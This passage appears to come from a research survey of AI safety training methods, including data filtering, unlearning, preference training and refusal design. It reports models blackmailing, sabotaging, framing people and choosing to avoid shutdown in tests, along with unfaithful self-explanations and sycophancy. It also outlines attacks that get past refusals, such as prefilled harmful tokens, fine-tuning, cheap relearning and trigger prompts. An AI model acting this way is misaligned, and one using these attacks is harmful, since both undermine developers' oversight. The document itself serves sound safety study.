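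For example, they gave the small open model OLMo 2 1B the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation" and let it write the article. A classifier labelled eight of ten articles as right-leaning. The program set the threshold at five and found five words that were each enough:

| Hidden word | Right-leaning articles out of 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Trump | 0 |
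| Democrat | 0 |
| accusation | 0 |
| challenges | 1 |
| to | 1 |

The word "to" in the last row has no political meaning, so the underscores themselves may have affected the model's output. With five separate explanations, calling any one word the cause is misleading.

The explanations predicted the model's behaviour on new headlines. The team chose 100 headlines containing many of the 20 words most often responsible for right-leaning articles, and 49.8% of the resulting articles were right-leaning, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. This comparison is weak, because headlines that mention Trump or Netanyahu differ from others in many ways. A better test replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu". The share of right-leaning articles fell to 31.4%, although the headlines were about the same events.

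### The model's own account

The cheapest explanation comes from asking the model why it gave an answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested such accounts by adding hints to prompts. Some exam questions came with a hint such as a professor's supposed answer. In another set, users asked whether someone had behaved badly and gave their own opinion first. Sampling with and without the hint showed whether it had changed the model's answer. When it had, the models rarely gave it as the reason:

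| Model | Named the hint on exam questions | Named the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 0% |

Training on CHIVE's explanations raised the larger model's figures to 70% and 61%, but it then cited the hint as a cause in about 30% of cases where the hint had made no difference. The smaller model became little better than chance.

These models explained themselves after answering. The reasoning that a model writes before answering may be a better guide, but it can also omit the real cause. Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, was asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, all 30 times, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the investigators moved the show to the bottom of the list, the model chose it only four times in 30.

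A model's written reasoning probably still helps predict its behaviour. Using the conversation alone, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.87 when the conversation included the model's reasoning and 0.81 in the tests without reasoning. The two tests covered different behaviours, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

After-the-fact explanations did worse on the same kind of test. The original models' explanations did not help any of five other models predict the effects of edits. Models trained on CHIVE's explanations gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

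The team tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider cannot get. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, and then trained each on the same data about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier research with the same two models had found an advantage in self-prediction on the narrower task of predicting the effect of hints, so the question remains open.

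## Filtering the training data

Before pretraining starts, developers can remove text from which a model could learn to produce unwanted outputs. This can prevent some of those outputs even if developers don't understand the model's inner workings. Most use only simple rules, such as blocking certain websites or explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes somewhat more extensive filtering. Beam's developers deleted duplicate passages to reduce memorisation, filtered out explicit material and removed sensitive personal details. They plan to add filters for individual harms later.

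Researchers have also tried to keep dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious, out of models. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An attacker can switch off a program that screens such a model's answers, or fine-tune the model to stop refusing. If the model never learned the dangerous facts, the attacker also has to teach it those facts.

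### A two-stage filter

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for text related to biological weapons. They targeted fairly harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for the dangerous kind, such as facts about virology and genetic engineering. The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a keyword list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training data. About 91.6% of pretraining documents pass at this stage, at very little cost.
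2. A small text classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it scores as likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. This spares, for example, a harmless text that happens to mention pathogens.

Because the classifier reads so few documents, it used only about 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

The team compared two versions of the filter. Training consisted of 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the first part and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first part but used the classifier in the second, where it removed only 5.0% of documents because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the keyword list had flagged.

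### What the filtered models did not know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about the proxy knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

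The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version, and did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Their scores on other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension did not appear to decline. However, the models are small, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered one got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

Anthropic got a weaker result with a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed

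$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

of the model's measurable knowledge and left two thirds of it.

### Filter errors and lost useful knowledge

A filter that removes whole documents also discards harmless text, such as the rest of an article about indoor farming that contains one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the unwanted tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject to preserve. They marked medical tokens in a sample of text using features from a sparse autoencoder, then trained a small classifier on that sample to mark them in the rest. During training, they replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder.

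For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced biology knowledge less than removing whole documents. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the equivalent was about one 30th of the compute. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and left scores in other subjects unchanged.

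Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, but this trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

Even a small rise in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch more unwanted text, but it will also catch more harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what remains, though this stricter filtering lowered performance in all areas.

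It is also hard to tell in advance whether a classifier will make a good filter. The Anthropic team tested six kinds on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. But when the team added it as a second step after a classifier that needed less compute, the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. The first classifier alone, with an F1 score of 0.94, produced the reduction of a third. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

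### Retraining a filtered model

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

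*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing time. O'Brien and colleagues accept that compute is a small obstacle but expect obtaining the data to be a larger one. Creating the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble.

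That argument fails where the data is public, as it is for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict the building blocks of proteins much as language models predict words. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins nearly unchanged. But fine-tuning the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for $47–79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

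### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering requires a developer to pretrain a new model, whereas unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished one while preserving everything else. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains that most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the text it should forget. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make that text less probable. Another, RMU, pushes the model's activations on that text towards a random direction.

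Unlearned knowledge usually comes back quickly with fine-tuning. To test for this, researchers can make a model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on half of them, and then ask about the other half. If the facts were gone, relearning one half should not restore the other. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% in tests of leading methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed.

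This is probably because fine-tuning changes how a model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself. One small adjustment to the weights blocks access to a fact, and another restores it. A model trained on filtered data instead has to learn the fact from the attacker's data.

However, the advantage of filtering varies a lot between experiments. For Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

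Circuit breaking is a related method that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It trains a small set of added weights to keep the activations on harmless text unchanged and to make those on harmful text perpendicular to the original ones. As a toy example, suppose the original activation on a harmful text is (3, 4) and later layers respond to its direction. Its dot product with itself is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. If circuit breaking changes the activation to (4, −3), its dot product with the original is 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, so the later layers receive no signal.

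In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking reduced scores on the multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. But circuit breaking soon stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text, so even a user with no bad intentions could undo it.

### When the prompt contains the missing information

Filtering keeps facts out of a model's weights, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. A model with a search tool could find such material itself.

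The team points out that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. That is less reassuring if the person needs help to understand or apply it.

Circuit breaking helps here because it affects how the model processes harmful text, including text in the prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also worked better than filtering alone when the prompt contained example questions and answers, or when an attacker altered the activations directly. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text.

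When a model stays on its developer's servers, its ability to use supplied information can be an advantage, because the developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

In November 2026 Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They again used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and used the most medical quarter of the removed text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on these examples. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

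$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{kept}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{medical}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the loss on the text named. The strength $c$ was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

Gradient ascent often damages a finished model's general abilities. It did much less harm during pretraining, perhaps because the ordinary training steps in between kept reinforcing everything else the model had learned.

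Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the number of tokens this took as a multiple of the number needed after document filtering alone:

| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
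| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

For the largest model, the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than without any filtering. The loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

In absolute terms, though, the largest DETER model needed only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. By the $6ND$ rule for training compute, one modern data-centre chip could do that in less than a minute. These amounts are also far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, without learning many facts.

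Glarou and Jaggi's longer attacks support this. After fine-tuning on well over 2.09 million tokens, the largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. But by the end of fine-tuning, token filtering was as effective as DETER on these questions. Nobody has yet tested DETER on larger models or on truly dangerous knowledge. Classifier errors could also do more harm than in ordinary filtering, because DETER may train the model against useful text that the classifier wrongly flags.

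### Toxic text

Filtering works less well for attitudes and habits than for knowledge. In one experiment, adding toxic text to the training data even made a model easier to detoxify. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. These are the average toxicity scores of the models' outputs on one test, from 0 to 100:

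| Method applied after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, but it was the less toxic of the two with every treatment, and the gap was largest with steering. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so suppressing it disturbs those concepts less. Linear probes did detect toxicity slightly more accurately in a model trained on 4chan text.

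Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. The best share of 4chan data would probably differ for larger models, and ordinary web text already contains some abuse.

This seems to conflict with the success of filtering for biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. Being rude or agreeing to help with a crime requires no special knowledge, and a model can pick up such behaviour from many kinds of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Image generators produce some unsafe pictures even when their training data contains none, according to *No Safe Dose* (2026). Filters would also miss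 traits passed on by subliminal learning.

Removing all knowledge of a subject might make it harder to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, if the model needs that knowledge to recognise them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with token filtering refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model with document filtering refused the others almost as often as medical questions. The token-filtered model probably only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Recognising toxicity is harder, because the same words can be abusive in one context and harmless in another.

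Developers can also change unsafe text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* describes a four-step method that includes filtering, rewriting unsafe web pages with safer context, and adding examples of refusals to the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models from this project were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

### Text about AI

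Pretraining data also contains a lot of writing about AI, including stories of machines that deceive or overthrow people. A model trained to act as an AI assistant might imitate those machines. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary data. Another was trained after a keyword filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

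The researchers described situations to each model and gave it a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
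| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the first model had only a weak preference for good behaviour, and the bad examples at most removed that preference. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI, and the effect carried over to situations the examples did not cover.

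All four models then went through the same assistant fine-tuning. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the first set, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. The model with bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary data, which resembles the 4chan result.

Good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers may not need to include them from the start, since adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining gave a rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% from including them throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* instead found a benefit from starting within the first fifth of pretraining, though with a different kind of safety data.

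The team tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting well over a long task, and trained each model only once. Even so, developers may be adopting the idea. A forum post, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, reports that Anthropic now trains Claude on documents and fiction in which an AI does the right thing in difficult moral situations.

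## Fine-tuning a model towards wanted behaviour

Pretraining data shapes a model's starting tendencies, but developers rely mainly on fine-tuning to make it answer helpfully and decline dangerous requests. They usually train it first on example answers and then on preferences between answers, and some also train it on written rules.

### Example answers and preferences

In the first step, a person or another model writes an answer $y$ to each prompt $x$. Training then minimises

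$$-\sum_t \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of the answer, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. This is the pretraining loss, except that only the answer counts. It makes the example more probable, but it doesn't show the model which other answers would be nearly as good and which would be terrible.

Comparisons supply some of that information. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and its training assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

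$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the annotator chose A is 73%. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the annotator chose A, and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if they chose B. Training changes the reward model's weights to reduce this loss over many pairs.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Since the scores are imperfect (as the goblins and the flattery showed), developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. Training maximises

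$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where KL is the KL divergence and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the original model chose A 20% of the time. With the scores above, the new model chooses A 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 65% at 0.5 and almost always at 0.1. A weak penalty therefore lets a small difference in score decide the answer, even if the difference comes from a quirk of the reward model.

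Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but no separate reward model. Solving the previous formula for the reward gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the preference formula, and the difference in scores becomes

$$r_A - r_B = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

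Training adjusts the language model itself until this difference predicts the annotators' choices. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference is 0.69 and the predicted chance of preferring A is 67%. DPO is simpler to run, but the model learns only from answers that someone has already collected.

### Training on written principles

Preference data shows a model which answer someone liked, but not why. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, adds the reasons. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. Developers add the relevant safety policy to each prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. A judge model discards unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning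 and answers, so it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour can work better when the examples explain the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. The team then generated new transcripts with an added instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. The model behaved well in both sets but explained its values more often in the new one, and training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%.

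A dataset that looked much less like the test worked even better. In this dataset, users face ethical dilemmas and the model advises them. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced the rate of unwanted behaviour to about 1%. Reaching that rate with the test-like transcripts had taken 85 million tokens. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

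Training on situations that resemble a test can make the test misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained this way.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team does not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

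Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that fine-tuning can easily override what a model learns from documents about wanted behaviour. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, though in conversation the model endorsed the charter about as much as before.

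The documents were also of limited help with rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. After fine-tuning on five of the charter's seven rules, the model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later training did not conflict with its documents. Written principles seem to help most where the rest of the training is consistent with them or does not address the same behaviour. A developer still has to find the examples and rewards that conflict with the principles.

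### From refusals to safe partial answers

Refusal training works poorly on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI gives the example of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a user asked for the same information in more suspicious words. Its response depended on the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the details of the answer.

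For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to what it calls safe completions. The model learns to answer harmless questions fully, give only general information on riskier ones, and otherwise decline with a reason and a safer alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer is

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. These made-up scores show the effect on a risky question:

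| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General overview with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses and about equally safe on the rest. GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on such questions and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

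However, safe-completion training slightly increased unsafe answers to malicious requests. OpenAI argues that these extra failures are probably less serious, because the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Similarly, on 620 biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety advice 2. The biology results are more informative about false refusals, because the prompts included harmless questions that sounded dangerous. The safe-completion model matched the refusal model on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness on the biology prompts.

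Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, and 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%. Other developers are also training models to explain themselves and offer alternatives, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026).

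### Why refusals can be only a few tokens deep

A model can pass a safety test because it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model with safety training, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, without safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

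The reverse also works. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ is a product:

$$P(h) = P(h_1) \times P(h_{2}, h_3, \dots \mid h_1)$$

Suppose safety training cuts the probability of the first harmful token to 0.1% but leaves a 90% probability that the model completes the harmful answer after that token. The total probability of a harmful answer is 0.09%, which looks safe, but anyone who gets the model past the first token has a 90% chance of getting the full answer. This also helps explain why repeated sampling eventually produces harmful answers.

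Ordinary training does little to reduce the chance that a model will continue a harmful answer once it has started one. People don't write example answers that start giving bomb instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote such examples artificially. They fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. These are the rates of harmful answers under different attacks:

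| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's ordinary answers became only slightly worse. A judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

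Newer methods also try to extend protection through the whole answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preference pairs in stages and reports that this suppresses unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of standard training has usually faded, the suppression was still 2.7 times as strong. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead takes the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and inserts them in the middle of an answer. Harmful content is much easier to detect from the activations at these tokens than from those at the answer's own tokens.

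### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Many companies fine-tune a finished model on their own data, and this can undo some of its safety training even when the data is harmless. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of an answer most, which is where the refusals are. They tried to prevent this by limiting how far those tokens' probabilities can move. In their method, the strength of each training update is the normal strength multiplied by

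$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \left(\pi / \pi_0\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

where $\pi/\pi_0$ is how many times more probable the training token has become since fine-tuning began. They set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for later ones. Once a token is ten times as probable as before, the update has 2% of its normal strength near the start of the answer and 89% later on.

Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the test requests. In the table, the task scores for summaries and database queries measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the maths scores are the percentage of correct answers.

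| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, limited | Task score, ordinary | Task score, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |

The method works well for most of these tasks, though it lowered the maths score by four points. It was hardly necessary for Gemma 1.1 7B on harmless data, since ordinary fine-tuning never raised the model's rate above 3%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose the limit, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

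More recent work suggests that the risk depends heavily on the data. In tests by Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026), ordinary harmless data weakened refusals only modestly, but some specially constructed harmless data weakened them substantially. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that take audio input on selected harmless recordings raised their compliance with harmful requests from single-digit percentages to as much as 87%. Developers therefore need to repeat their safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, because checking a dataset for harmful content is not enough.

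### Finding side effects nobody thought to test for

Safety tests detect only the changes that someone thought to measure. In May 2026, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, published a method that searches for others. It compares a model before and after a change in four steps:

1. Group a large set of prompts by topic and have both versions answer them.
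2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and have it propose a difference between the versions.
3. Give the proposal to a second language model, along with new answers that don't show which version wrote them. Keep the proposal if it helps this model tell the versions apart, using a statistical test that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.
4. Summarise the surviving proposals as a list of themes.

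To check the method, the team instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas. In every run, at least one surviving proposal described the right persona, even though the team counted only prompts about other traits. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona.

Changing ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B had surprisingly broad effects. One of the facts had Tirana, the capital of Albania, as its answer, and the edited model drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in reply to unrelated prompts. It also endorsed dominance and justified harm or deception more often. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

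The method found far fewer differences in a version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned *Harry Potter*. It found none on 135 groups of prompts about personality and values. On 50 groups of prompts about people and other named subjects, it found about ten, mostly vaguer answers and more factual errors. The lack of differences on personality and values is reassuring, because a method that always found differences would be useless for auditing.

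At about $0.09 per proposal, checking all 200 groups of prompts costs around $18. The method relies on typical answers, so it can miss rare failures and any behaviour its prompts don't bring out. A surviving proposal can also contain wrong details, because it only has to help tell the two versions apart.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning a side effect. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals.

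The likely reason is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a 1% probability without the instruction and 90% with it. The instruction then lowers the loss on that answer from 4.6 to 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general habits.

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misalignment in models trained on three datasets, including one of insecure code. The models also learned the narrow task, so those trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

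In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently tested the idea on four other problems, one of which involved false statements. They trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which the user always proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the model praises it. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Telling it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but usually made the model slightly less accurate at maths.

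The wording matters a great deal. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" at the start of one such instruction made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In the four cases they could measure, how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 with how well it worked. But the developer has to know what behaviour to expect, and a safety-trained model may refuse to act it out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out emergent misalignment, possibly for this reason.

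### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Another common precaution is to mix harmless or safety data into the training set. Like inoculation, this can make a model look safer than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when they added a system prompt with an instruction to format answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

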